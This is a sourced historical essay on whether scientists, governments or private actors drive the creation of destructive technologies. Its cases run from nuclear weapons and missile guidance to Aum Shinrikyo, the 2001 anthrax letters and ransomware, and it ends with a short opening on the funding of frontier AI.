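Zuckerman was a zoologist who had studied the effects of bombing in the Second World War. He became chief scientific adviser to the Ministry of Defence in 1960 and, according to Archives Hub's *Solly Zuckerman*, advised successive governments as a whole from 1965 until 1971. In a lecture published in 1980, he said that a new warhead usually began as a proposal from somebody in a laboratory. The military chiefs then passed the proposal on as a military need, so it already had a justification when it reached a minister.

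Zuckerman's evidence came mostly from what he had seen in office. In *Britain and the bomb*, Zuckerman (1981) repeated his remark from twenty years earlier that no military genius or experience had gone into the design of intercontinental missiles. He told WGBH in an interview that the people who decided to bring nuclear artillery shells to Europe had never seen one fired. In the war games he examined in which both sides used such weapons, the fighting either destroyed the region it was meant to defend or escalated. This suggests that nobody had worked out a military need for the shells very carefully, although an army can ask for a weapon without understanding it.

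Herbert York was the first director of the Livermore laboratory in California, which opened in 1952 as a rival to Los Alamos, and he later ran the Pentagon's research. In *Race to Oblivion* (1970), he argued that the United States had taken most of the big steps in the arms race first, often because technical enthusiasts had exaggerated what the Soviet Union was doing. He also gave an example of a requirement with little connection to any military purpose. The first American intercontinental missiles had to carry a one-megaton warhead, which largely determined their size, and York could find no better reason for that figure than that a million is a round number.

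York and Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, had already written that the arms race left both sides with more military power and less security, and that this dilemma had no technical solution. Garrett Hardin made the passage famous by opening *The tragedy of the commons* (1968) with it.

If Zuckerman and York are right that scientists create the demand for their own weapons, a government can slow the arms race by restricting research and testing, without first settling its quarrel with the enemy. Zuckerman proposed to halt all development of new warheads and missiles, and he thought politicians would "have to take charge of the technical men". In 1978 Harold Agnew, the director of Los Alamos, and his counterpart at Livermore went to see President Carter to argue against the ban on all nuclear tests that he was negotiating. No treaty followed, and Agnew later claimed that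 they had changed Carter's mind. But Agnew had an interest in taking the credit, and Carter also faced opposition from the military and the Senate.

It is less clear that these scientists acted independently of those in power. Governments had founded the laboratories and renewed their budgets every year in the expectation of better weapons, whereas Gatling had no such arrangement with anybody. A physicist at Livermore who proposed a new warhead was therefore answering a standing request. The German ordinance that required chemists to report useful poisons was a similar request, though the physicist was much keener to comply. Zuckerman also conceded that military chiefs, industry and voters put pressure on American senators, so scientists were not the only people pressing for new weapons. He said he did not know how such decisions were made in Moscow.

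### Evangelista's comparison of the two superpowers

In *Innovation and the Arms Race* (1988), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista tried to find out who pressed for new weapons in the United States and the Soviet Union. He divided weapons development in each country into five stages.

| Stage | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scientists and officers see a technical possibility and propose a weapon | Secrecy and rigid hierarchy stifle proposals from below |
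| 2 | They build agreement among colleagues, laboratories and military services | Institutes do background research, without commitment to a weapon |
| 3 | They promote the weapon to Congress and senior officials | Leaders respond to a foreign development |
| 4 | An outside threat opens a window for the proposal | Leaders mobilise people and money |
| 5 | Senior leaders endorse the weapon | Factories mass-produce it |

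The important difference is that American political leaders endorse a weapon at the end of the process, when it already has powerful supporters, while Soviet leaders start the serious work in the middle. A foreign threat prompts the Soviet decision, whereas in the United States it helps people win support for a weapon they already wanted.

Evangelista tested this on tactical nuclear weapons, which armies would use on or near a battlefield rather than against distant cities. The American army showed little early interest. In 1947–48 its staff college taught a course on trends in warfare that discussed atomic weapons, but Evangelista found no sign in the syllabus that they might support troops in battle. The interest came from scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, who chaired a Pentagon panel on the possibilities, and from a few officers, such as General James Gavin. After the Korean War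 began in June 1950, the advocates could argue that Western Europe might be attacked next. Project Vista, a study at the California Institute of Technology, recommended tactical nuclear weapons for Europe's defence in February 1952. According to the notes to Evangelista's *Issue-area and foreign policy revisited* (1989), the United States secretly deployed some that spring in Britain and with its ships in the Mediterranean.

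The Soviet leadership began its main effort on smaller atomic bombs after the American deployments became public in 1953. In September 1954 the army exploded an atomic bomb in an exercise with about 45,000 troops to see how they would fight on a nuclear battlefield. Soviet designers had worked on smaller bombs earlier, but Evangelista found no campaign by scientists or officers to persuade the leadership to adopt them.

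Evangelista explains the contrast by how each country was organised. American scientists could move between universities, firms and government, and one agency could take up an idea that another had rejected. Soviet scientists often did not know what people in the next institute were doing. The centralised Soviet system was better at concentrating resources once the leaders had decided what to do (*How technology fuels the arms race*, 1988), and Evangelista adds that Soviet industry suited the mass production of fairly simple designs. He therefore suggested an arms-control bargain in which the Americans would restrain their technology and the Soviets would reduce their numbers of weapons.

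This is the best evidence against the request reading, because Evangelista used dated documents to establish who proposed what before the threat appeared. His evidence is stronger for the United States, where he had declassified memoranda, than for the Soviet Union, where the archives were closed and he had to rely mainly on memoirs, military journals and published interviews. Such sources would leave out a suppressed proposal.

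Later evidence partly supports him. The physicist Andrei Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that in the early 1960s he thought of a giant nuclear torpedo to destroy enemy ports. He mentioned it to an admiral, who was disgusted by the mass slaughter it would involve, and Sakharov dropped the idea. But Soviet designers could lobby successfully if they had political connections. Vladimir Chelomei, a missile designer, hired Nikita Khrushchev's son in 1958 and benefited greatly from Khrushchev's favour.

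Accounts of the American side differ in a similar way. In March 1983 President Reagan announced a programme to defend the United States against missiles, which critics called Star Wars. Evangelista attributes the programme mainly to physicists and weapons designers at government laboratories, particularly Livermore. He notes that by March 1982, a year before the speech, the missile defence budget had already risen 57 percent in a year and was due to double in the next. Zuckerman, in *Star Wars in a nuclear world*, puts more weight on the president. If anybody else had invited scientists to make nuclear weapons obsolete, he writes, the suggestion would have attracted about as much attention as a request to square the circle. The two accounts are compatible, because the laboratories had the idea and the beginnings of a budget but needed Reagan to turn the idea into a national programme.

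### The hydrogen bomb

The decision to build the hydrogen bomb is a useful case because scientists argued on both sides and many documents are now public. In 1941 Enrico Fermi suggested to Edward Teller, another refugee physicist, that an atomic bomb might produce enough heat to make hydrogen nuclei fuse and release far more energy. Teller worked on such a bomb, known as the "Super", for much of the war. It remained a low priority until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb sooner than most American officials had expected.

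Teller now campaigned for a crash programme, as did Ernest Lawrence, who ran the radiation laboratory at Berkeley, and his colleague Luis Alvarez. They lobbied officials, military officers and members of Congress. They found allies in Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, and Lewis Strauss, one of five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that made the country's nuclear weapons. In early October, Strauss wrote to his fellow commissioners, urging them to make the Super.

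The commission consulted its General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired and which the law had set up to advise on "scientific and technical matters" (Buckley, Conant and colleagues, 1952, *A report by the AEC General Advisory Committee*). Eight of its nine members met on 29 and 30 October 1949. Their report, General Advisory Committee (1949), says that only a full test could show whether a design would work, but that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Once designers could ignite it, they could keep enlarging the explosion by adding deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen, until the weapon was too big for an aircraft or ship to carry.

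None of the eight would endorse a high-priority programme. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to promise unconditionally not to build the Super, which they thought might become a weapon of genocide. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" but wanted to invite other countries to make the same promise. Both groups argued that the United States had enough atomic bombs to retaliate with if the Soviet Union built a Super. Fermi and Rabi thought the United States could probably detect a Soviet test, so a pledge might work even without inspections.

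Glenn Seaborg, the absent member, was in Europe. He had written beforehand that he deplored the prospect of the programme but could not conclude that the country should forgo it, so the committee would have looked less united if he had attended.

In the same report, the General Advisory Committee also asked for more effort on tactical atomic weapons, studies of how to produce more bomb material, and work on "boosters", which use a small amount of fusion to strengthen an atomic bomb. Oppenheimer and his colleagues thus resisted one weapon while pressing for others, which is consistent with Evangelista's account of where tactical weapons came from.

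The commission voted three to two against a crash programme. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had not asked for the hydrogen bomb before that autumn but now supported it. On 31 January 1950 Truman met the three officials he had appointed to advise him. According to the usual account, the meeting lasted seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, heard that they could, and said that the United States had no choice. He announced the same day that he had told the commission to continue work on the hydrogen bomb.

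Both sides in the debate over the hydrogen bomb could cite scientific advisers, as officials could in 1945. Teller and Lawrence helped create demand for the bomb by describing what an enemy might do, but they were not indispensable. Strauss and McMahon were already receptive, the Soviet test had alarmed nearly everyone, and the proposal would very likely have reached Truman without Teller, though perhaps some months later. The advisers who opposed the bomb knew at least as much physics as those in favour, but they lost because Truman was more afraid of a Soviet hydrogen bomb than of an American one.

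Truman had ordered a weapon that nobody knew how to build. During 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and others calculated that Teller's design would need far more tritium, a scarce and expensive form of hydrogen, than he had assumed, and probably would not work even then. Early in 1951 Ulam thought of using an atomic explosion to compress the fusion fuel before igniting it, and Teller realised that radiation from the explosion could compress the fuel. The first full test, in the Pacific in November 1952, yielded about ten megatons, roughly 700 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb.

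Oppenheimer dropped his opposition when he saw the new design. In 1954, at the commission's hearings on whether he could keep his security clearance, he said that the 1949 programme had been "a tortured thing", but that the 1951 programme was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". He also said that when scientists see something technically sweet, they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded.

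Oppenheimer's remark that the design was "technically sweet" has two weaknesses as evidence that curiosity drove the hydrogen bomb, although people often take it as a confession. Truman gave the order more than a year before that design existed, so its elegance explains why the objections faded but not why the programme began. Oppenheimer was also defending himself against the charge that he had obstructed the bomb, so it helped him to say that his doubts had been partly technical and that he had given them up. Yet in 1949 he had signed a statement that a super bomb "should never be produced", a moral objection that no improvement in the design could answer.

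By the time of the hydrogen bomb programme, even prominent builders had become replaceable. Teller left Los Alamos in 1951 after a quarrel over who should run the work, and the laboratory built the test device without him. Hans Bethe, one of the most respected physicists in the country, refused to join in 1949 but later changed his mind. He said afterwards that somebody else would have done the work if he had not. The General Advisory Committee's opposition did not stop the government from finding people willing to proceed, and lobbying by Teller and Lawrence soon helped create a second laboratory, at Livermore.

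Whether American restraint would have led to Soviet restraint is still disputed. The committee thought it "by no means certain" that the Russians would produce a Super within a decade. They tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion in August 1953 and a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955. York argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the committee had still been right to recommend restraint, because the United States could have waited for a Soviet test and caught up quickly. Sakharov, who helped design both Soviet bombs, thought Stalin would have seen American restraint as either a trick or stupidity. His team had started work in 1948, before Truman's order, so a promise from Washington is unlikely to have stopped them. York's argument does not depend on Soviet restraint, because he thought the United States could safely wait even if the Soviets went ahead.

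### Project Hindsight

In the mid-1960s the Pentagon tried to trace where the ideas in its weapons came from, mainly to find out whether its spending on research had been worthwhile. The final report, *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), covers 20 weapons and other pieces of military equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a howitzer, two sea mines and a transport aircraft.

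A team of scientists and engineers examined each system on paper for technology that an earlier system with a similar purpose had not used. They traced each novelty back to "events", each of which was a new idea together with the work that first tested whether it was feasible. The teams usually had about three months per system. They recorded 710 events, which the report estimates is between a third and a half of what a more thorough search might have found.

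The results appear to support demand pull very strongly. Sherwin and Isenson (1967), who ran the project and summarised it in *Science*, classified 91 percent of the events as technology and 9 percent as science. A recognised defence need motivated nearly 95 percent of the events. Only 0.3 percent, about two of the 710 events, came from undirected science, meaning research meant to extend knowledge without a particular application in mind.

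The 95 percent figure includes latent demand, meaning needs that a researcher can recognise without receiving a request. By the final report's stricter measure, 61 percent of the events were aimed at the requirements of a specific system. The other 39 percent did not begin with an order for a particular weapon.

The evidence supports the funding interpretation better. The report estimates that the Defense Department spent about $10 billion on science and technology during the period when most of the events occurred, while industry and other federal agencies spent about $6 billion. If the department had been able to borrow freely from everyone else's research, about 40 percent of the useful events should have come from outside. But the department had paid for 95 percent of them, directly or through its contractors. However, defence research is presumably more useful for weapons than other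 research, so one would expect the department's share of the useful events to exceed its share of the spending.

The department also often ordered weapons before the technology for them existed. For the Lance missile, 41 percent of the events happened after development had begun, and for Minuteman II, 60 percent did. This looks like what McNeill called command technology. But according to the report, the department had started work on Lance and two other systems after being wrongly assured that the necessary knowledge already existed. It attributes this mistake to engineers who had extrapolated too optimistically from their experience. The engineers were therefore at least partly responsible for these orders.

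The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the undirected science in the United States, sponsored a reply called TRACES, published in 1968. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology traced five innovations, including the contraceptive pill, the video recorder and the electron microscope, back about fifty years or more. They identified 341 key events and classified roughly 70 percent as research without a practical mission. Much of that research took place two or three decades before the innovation.

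Each study's findings suited its sponsor, but the studies don't quite contradict each other, because they looked at different products over different periods. The Pentagon's teams counted only work done since the Second World War, so they could not include the discovery of fission in 1938 among the origins of a nuclear warhead. Sherwin and Isenson acknowledged this limit. They wrote that even highly applied research often took five to ten years to be used in a weapon, and that their results did not cast doubt on the value of undirected science over fifty years or more.

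The choice of systems biased the results towards demand pull even more than the short period did. Like a list of famous weapons, the sample left out failures, such as the nuclear-powered bomber, on which the United States spent about $1 billion before cancelling it in 1961. Where possible, the study also chose weapons that had replaced earlier ones with the same job, so the need for them was already well established. Mowery and Rosenberg criticised Project Hindsight along with other demand-pull studies. In *Enhancing Army Science and Technology* (2007), Chait, Lyons and colleagues repeated the exercise for the Abrams tank, the Apache helicopter and two missiles, all of which had also succeeded.

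The project also provides little evidence about the weapons that worried Zuckerman and York most. It included two nuclear warheads, but the data on them were too thin for all the analyses. Most of the events it recorded were improvements to components. Such a study can show that engineers developed a better gyroscope because a missile needed one, but not who first persuaded the government to want the missile. Zuckerman's account of how weapons began is therefore compatible with nearly all of Hindsight's figures.

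### Two scientists with access to leaders

Evangelista's account of Soviet innovation does not easily explain cases in which a scientist appealed directly to the country's leaders, as Yuri Ovchinnikov did in the early 1970s. Ovchinnikov was a molecular biologist and a leading figure in the Soviet Academy of Sciences. According to several people who later worked in the programme, he persuaded Leonid Brezhnev and the military that genetic engineering could produce new biological weapons. The Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons since the 1920s, so Ovchinnikov revived and expanded an existing programme. In the years after the government signed the 1972 treaty banning these weapons, it set up Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation that secretly developed them and eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

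Ovchinnikov had a professional reason to make this proposal. Soviet genetics was still recovering from the decades in which Trofim Lysenko, a favourite of Stalin's, had suppressed it, and military money could pay for laboratories that biologists would otherwise not get. Von Braun had reasoned similarly about rockets. Ovchinnikov could also point to the rapid progress of Western biologists, which made his proposal look like a response to a foreign development, as Evangelista would expect. The evidence comes largely from participants' memoirs and interviews, and Ovchinnikov, who died in 1988, is a convenient person for them to blame. But in a centralised state, one well-placed scientist could probably achieve what required a coalition in the United States.

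In India, Homi Bhabha founded the institutions that could build a weapons programme, so he had no existing one to win over. He was a Cambridge-trained physicist from a wealthy family with ties to the Tata industrialists, and in 1944 he asked a Tata trust to fund an institute for fundamental physics. He befriended Jawaharlal Nehru, India's first prime minister, who put him in charge of its atomic energy commission in 1948. Bhabha reported directly to the prime minister, and his department worked in secret with little parliamentary oversight. By 1964 it had a reactor supplied by Canada and a plant that could extract plutonium from the reactor's fuel.

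China tested its first atomic bomb that October. Eight days later Bhabha said on Indian radio that fifty atomic bombs would cost about $21 million. He based this on American prices for nuclear explosives intended for civil engineering and left out the cost of the reactors and plants needed to make the material. The new prime minister, Lal Bahadur Shastri, opposed building a bomb, but under pressure from his party he allowed Bhabha to study an underground nuclear explosion for peaceful purposes.

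Both men died in January 1966. Bhabha's successor, Vikram Sarabhai, disliked the project and stopped it, though some of the scientists carried on with related work. India exploded a device in May 1974, after Sarabhai's death, on Indira Gandhi's authority. The armed forces had almost no part in the decision. Bhabha's death probably delayed the Indian bomb but did not prevent it, because he had left behind a large organisation whose members knew how to make one.

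The political scientist Scott Sagan used India as a central example in his 1996 article *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, which set out three models. In the security model, a state seeks the bomb because a rival threatens it. In the domestic politics model, a coalition of scientists, officers and politicians promotes the bomb because it serves their interests, and may exaggerate foreign threats to get it. In the norms model, leaders want the bomb, or give it up, because of what they think a modern and respectable state should have. Sagan illustrated this model with France, whose leaders associated the bomb with being a great power.

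Scientists have a leading role only in the domestic politics model. Sagan thought this model explained India's record better than the security model did, since a government that urgently feared China would hardly have waited almost ten years after the Chinese test to conduct its own. But India may have lacked the means to respond much faster, or hoped for protection from the nuclear powers. The security model is hard to refute in any one case, because most states can point to some threat and officials usually justify the bomb on security grounds. The timing of decisions is better evidence than the reasons officials give for them. Judging by the timing, China's bomb mattered in India mainly because Bhabha was ready to use it to press for an Indian one.

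### How missiles became accurate

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie questioned whether it makes sense to look for one side that started the push for new weapons. Drawing on interviews with many of the people involved, his book *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) studied how American and Soviet engineers made long-range missiles accurate enough to hit a target the size of a missile silo. These missiles use inertial guidance, in which onboard instruments measure the missile's acceleration and use it to calculate its position, so it needs no outside signal.

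In the 1940s some physicists doubted that inertial guidance could work well over long distances. Charles Stark Draper, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, believed it could. He set about perfecting the gyroscopes and finding people who would pay for them, and he trained many of the officers who later ran air force programmes. Project Hindsight's evidence is consistent with this account. Inertial guidance was among the four areas of science that served the largest number of the weapons it studied. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering found that most of this research had been independent of any specific weapon, although the people directing it knew exactly what design engineers needed.

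Draper needed a sponsor who wanted accuracy to do this, and not every sponsor did. Much of the air force wanted to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos, which required great precision. The navy officers in charge of Polaris, the first American submarine missile, mainly wanted a force that could survive an attack and strike back at cities. That required much less precision, and for years the officers resisted demands for more. In the air force, engineers' promises of better guidance made attacks on silos seem practical, and officers' plans for such attacks justified the money for better guidance.

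MacKenzie concluded that missile accuracy kept improving because people expected it to and invested accordingly, not because the technology had a natural momentum. His best evidence comes from civil aviation, where airlines bought inertial navigation systems based on the same principles. Once these systems could guide an airliner across an ocean, the airlines had little reason to pay for more precision. Manufacturers worked on making them cheaper and more reliable, while missile designers, funded by the air force, kept reducing the error.

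## Poison gas, anthrax and malware made without a government order

Hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles cost so much that only governments could buy them. If cost is the main reason governments sponsor destructive technologies, people without state backing should succeed in making the cheap ones but not the expensive ones.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Shoko Asahara, a nearly blind acupuncturist, opened a yoga school in Tokyo in 1984 and turned it into a religious movement, Aum Shinrikyo, which had about 4,000 followers by the end of 1989. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) give the fullest account of its weapons in *Aum Shinrikyo*. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, told VICE that after September 2001 people were debating whether terrorists could build such weapons, although one group had already tried. He and his co-authors interviewed former members, some on death row. The prison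 allowed them an hour at a time and no recordings. Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, did not talk to them, so the account of his failures comes mostly from his colleagues.

In 1989 members killed a follower who wanted to leave. They then killed a lawyer who represented followers' families, along with his wife and baby son. In February 1990 Asahara and 24 others stood for parliament. The campaign cost about $7 million, and Asahara won 1,783 votes. He decided that the public was not worth saving and ordered four senior followers to obtain botulinum toxin, a nerve poison that bacteria produce.

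That spring and summer, the group made an estimated 450 tonnes of liquid it believed was poisonous, according to Danzig and colleagues. Members sprayed it from trucks at targets that included two American naval bases and the parliament. Nobody fell ill, and nobody outside the group noticed. One follower slipped into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning. In 1993 the group released anthrax from a building in Tokyo, but the strain was apparently a harmless one that vets use as a vaccine. Neighbours complained about the smell. The police took samples, but nobody tested them until 1995, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

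The chemical programme went better. In 1993 Hideo Murai, one of Asahara's closest deputies, told the chemist Masami Tsuchiya that enemies might attack the group with poison gas, and told him to find out how to identify it. Tsuchiya said he made his first few grams of sarin, one of the nerve agents that Schrader's team had discovered, for this defensive purpose. Murai then asked for about 70 tonnes. The group built a factory and assigned about 100 followers to it, and the United Nations later estimated the cost of the building and its contents at $30 million. The factory never produced any sarin, and all the sarin in the group's attacks came from small laboratory batches.

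The group twice failed to kill the head of a rival religious organisation. In the second attempt, the attackers' truck caught fire and the gas nearly killed one of them. In June 1994 the group released sarin in the city of Matsumoto to kill judges who were about to rule in a case against it. The judges survived, but the gas killed eight other people and injured about 200. Bleek writes that the group's attempts to assassinate individuals with other chemicals always failed, but according to the chronology in the Danzig study, members killed a man with the nerve agent VX that December.

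On 1 January 1995 the press reported traces of nerve agent near the compound, and the group's leaders had the stock destroyed. In March they learned that the police were planning a raid and hurriedly made a weaker batch. Five members released it on Tokyo underground trains on 20 March, killing 13 people. The official count of more than 6,000 injured consists mainly of people who sought compensation, and Danzig and colleagues think only a few hundred suffered serious physical harm.

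Although Aum had no state behind it, Asahara acted as its sponsor. He ordered the weapons, controlled the money and chose many of the targets. His doctor, Tomomasa Nakagawa, said that everything the group did depended on Asahara's mood. The request reading therefore fits Aum quite well, with a cult leader in place of a government. Asahara's followers also found it harder to refuse than most weapons scientists had. When Nakagawa became depressed after helping to kill the lawyer's family, Asahara shut him in a tiny cell for a month with recordings of Asahara's sermons playing day and night.

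Some of the pressure also came from the builders. Endo kept pressing Asahara to use germs, apparently because Tsuchiya's success with sarin threatened Endo's position. In November 1993 the group attacked the same man with both sarin and botulinum. Using both made little military sense, but it allowed Endo to claim part of the credit if the attack worked.

### Why money was not enough

Aum wanted biological weapons and had plenty of money. Danzig and colleagues argue that the success of such a programme depends on its supply of skills, and that secrecy kept Aum's supply small. The group claimed as many as 65,000 members, most of them in Russia, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), but Bleek counts only about a dozen who personally carried out its crimes. Asahara gave the work to people he trusted. Endo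 had trained with viruses but had to work with bacteria, and he owed his rank largely to his religious standing and fundraising.

A government can advertise for bacteriologists and ask outside experts why an experiment failed. It also doesn't have to hide from its own police. The Japanese police were slow to suspect Aum, but they unintentionally disrupted its work several times. In 1990 they arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, and the others, expecting a raid, dismantled their weapons facilities. For these reasons, Danzig and colleagues consider a terrorist group with a government's help much more dangerous than one without it.

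Aum caused some of its own failure. The abstract of *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* cites fantastical thinking, ideological constraints and a capricious leadership as causes. Asahara's followers bought land in Australia to look for uranium, and Danzig described their ideas about nuclear weapons to VICE as "somewhat fantastical". Governments can have capricious leaders too, but the German army's officers had protected the V-2 from Hitler's changes of mind, and nobody in Aum was in a position to do the same.

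Bleek thinks the group's bungling mattered about as much as the difficulty of the task, so a more competent group might do better. Nakagawa believed that Aum itself would have mass-produced sarin within a few more years. He may have been right about sarin, but there is no evidence in the record that Endo was close to a working biological weapon.

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. The letters killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI first pursued Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. The government later cleared him and paid him a settlement. Investigators then turned to Bruce Ivins, who had spent decades at the same laboratory working on anthrax vaccines. He killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors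 were preparing to charge him, so the case never went to trial.

The Department of Justice set out its evidence in the *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010). Its main scientific claim, quoted in Harvard National Security Journal's *FBI Closes Amerithrax Investigation* (2010), was that investigators had "conclusively" traced the spores to a batch that Ivins created and maintained. The department also concluded that he had acted alone.

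In February 2011 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, disputed the word "conclusively". It reported that the genetic evidence was consistent with Ivins's flask being the source of the spores but did not prove it, and that science alone could not establish where they came from. The FBI and the Justice Department replied that they had never relied on science alone. Their case also included Ivins's late nights in the laboratory, his emails and what they regarded as attempts to mislead them. The committee had not examined that evidence, so its report weakened the case against Ivins without clearing him. The committee did accept that the spores belonged to a strain that relatively few laboratories held, so the attacker probably had some connection to one of them.

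If the FBI was right, the US government had paid for the scientist, his laboratory and the spores in order to protect people from anthrax, and nobody in the government had asked for an attack. The case fits the funding reading only in that public money made the attack possible, and it does not fit the request or use readings at all.

Prosecutors suggested that Ivins wanted to rescue his vaccine programme. If they were right, this was an extreme case of Zuckerman's complaint that government scientists create the demand for their own work. Federal spending on defence against biological weapons rose after the letters, from several hundred million dollars a year to several billion. But the motive is among the weaker parts of the case, because it depends on inferring the intentions of a man who died before he could answer.

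Aum spent years on biological weapons and killed nobody with them, while one person with the right training apparently killed five people by mailing a few anthrax letters. This suggests that skill matters more than money, but doesn't prove it, because the sender also started with dangerous spores, which Aum never obtained.

### Worms and ransomware

Malicious software needs no factory or raw materials. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, wrote a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the internet. He said he wanted to show how poor the security was. The program checked whether a machine already had a copy, but Morris worried that administrators would fake the answer, so he made it ignore the answer one time in seven. This was often enough that copies piled up and machines slowed down or stopped. The usual estimate, little better than a guess,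 is that the program reached 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet. Morris received probation, community service and a fine of $10,050.

Nobody ordered or paid for Morris's worm. The American government had paid for much of the early internet, but he depended on that money only as every other user did.

Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Many of its makers now run it as a service. They maintain the program, and "affiliates" use it to break into networks and then share the ransom with them. LockBit, for several years the most active of these services, took 20 percent of each ransom. In May 2024 American prosecutors charged a Russian, Dmitry Khoroshev, with running it, and alleged that the group had attacked more than 2,500 victims and taken at least $500 million.

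The builder and the user are different people here, as when an arms firm sells to an army. But the victims' payments fund the next version, so the developers need no rich backer. They do benefit from a tolerant government, such as Russia's, which rarely arrests hackers who attack only foreigners. Armstrong and von Braun needed much more from the state than to be left alone.

### What still took a state

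Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges that Iran was using to enrich uranium at Natanz. It changed their speed while showing the operators normal readings. Journalists who investigated it attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially acknowledged it.

Other parts of the Stuxnet attack were probably harder than writing the program. The security company Symantec guessed that the writing took five to ten core developers about six months, which a successful ransomware gang could afford. But the attackers also needed to know the layout of a secret plant, get the program into a network with no internet connection, and test it on similar centrifuges. *The New York Times* reported in 2011 that Israel had such centrifuges at its nuclear site at Dimona. By one outside estimate, Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. A criminal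 gang able to do this would still have had no obvious way to make money from it.

Other people can sometimes get hold of malware that a government has paid to develop. The National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence agency, developed a tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows, and an unidentified group published it in April 2017. The following month somebody used it to spread WannaCry, ransomware that reached more than 200,000 computers and disrupted British hospitals. The American and British governments blamed North Korea, but by then the tool was available to any criminal who wanted it. A stolen program is ready to use, without the kind of facility, like Peenemünde, that a thief would need to build a rocket from a stolen design.

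Recent figures show that criminals and governments tend to carry out different kinds of cyberattack. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* of October 2025 found that at least 52 percent of attacks with a known motive aimed at extortion or ransom, and only 4 percent purely at espionage. In April 2025, Google's threat researchers reported on the software flaws that attackers had exploited during 2024 before the makers could fix them. Such flaws are expensive to find or buy. Government spies and the customers of spyware companies such as NSO accounted for more than half of those Google could attribute.

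So criminals carry out most of the attacks, while governments and their suppliers use most of the expensive flaws. Microsoft's 4 percent figure for espionage must be too low, since spies try to stay hidden and extortionists have to make themselves known. Some governments also steal money. The FBI blamed North Korea for taking about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, nearly twice the $814 million that the analysis company Chainalysis estimated all ransomware victims had paid in 2024. That theft would count as crime in a tally by motive.

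### Does a lower cost mean more makers without sponsors?

In computing the answer is clearly yes, since thousands of people now live off attacks that no government ordered. For other weapons, time and secrecy matter as well as money. As a rule of thumb, Danzig and colleagues suggest that a conventional weapon takes days to make, a chemical weapon weeks, a biological weapon months and a nuclear weapon years. The longer the work takes, the more time the police have to notice it, a risk that governments hardly face.

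The number of known attempts is probably lower than the true number. Outsiders did not recognize Aum's attacks of 1990 and 1993 when they happened, and learned about them only because the group later killed people with sarin and its members talked.

One objection is that very few people want to cause mass harm. Most hackers want money and need their victims to stay in business. After an attack shut down a major American fuel pipeline in 2021, the ransomware group responsible said it had not meant to cause problems for society. But even a small share of people can be dangerous if many are able to make a weapon. If one person in a million would use a weapon that could kill thousands, the expected number of attackers is 0.001 when 1,000 people can make it and ten when ten million can. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" starts from a similar worry.

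This arithmetic assumes that people who can make the weapon are as likely to use it as anybody else. That is probably too pessimistic as long as making the weapon takes years of training, because a trained biologist usually has a career to lose and colleagues who might notice something odd. If Ivins was guilty, neither stopped him. A tool that let untrained people make the weapon would remove this protection as well as the expense.

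Cheap materials matter less if skill stays scarce. In Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig says that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while a trained chemist can follow a recipe. This explains Aum's results well, though it comes largely from comparing two men, one of whom was much better at his job. Software is different because a finished program contains much of its author's skill. A ransomware affiliate doesn't need to know how to write the program he uses, and AI agents that carry out attacks could further reduce the skill he needs.

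Forecasters have overestimated this danger before. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) recalls that after Aum's attacks, prominent Americans predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. No such attack happened in that time. The forecasters had considered how available the materials and knowledge were, but had perhaps paid too little attention to how badly Aum had done with both.

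The cheap tools in these cases have also killed far fewer people than states' weapons. In June 2025 a London hospital trust confirmed that a ransomware attack on its blood-testing supplier had contributed to a patient's death, but such confirmed cases are rare. Sarin allows a more direct comparison, because a state has used it too. In August 2013 rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. The United States put the dead at 1,429 and blamed the Syrian government, which denied responsibility. Britain estimated at least 350 deaths, still more than 25 times the number who died on the Tokyo underground. Aum's attackers carried their sarin in plastic bags, whereas the Syrian army had stockpiles, rockets and trained crews.

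Cheap weapons can also kill on an enormous scale when a state organises the killers. In Rwanda in 1994, soldiers, militias and civilians murdered at least half a million Tutsi in about a hundred days, many of them with machetes and clubs. The people who controlled the government and army mobilised the killers, set up roadblocks to catch those who fled, and made sure that nobody would be punished for killing their neighbours.

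## Who started, paid for and ordered advanced AI, 1956–2026

Frontier AI is evidence against the idea that only governments pay for the most expensive dangerous technologies. The industry now spends far more each year than the atomic bomb cost, even after adjusting for inflation, and most of the money has come from investors and technology companies. The American military funded much of the early research, but it got today's models by buying products that companies had already built for other customers.

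### Military money from Dartmouth to Strategic Computing

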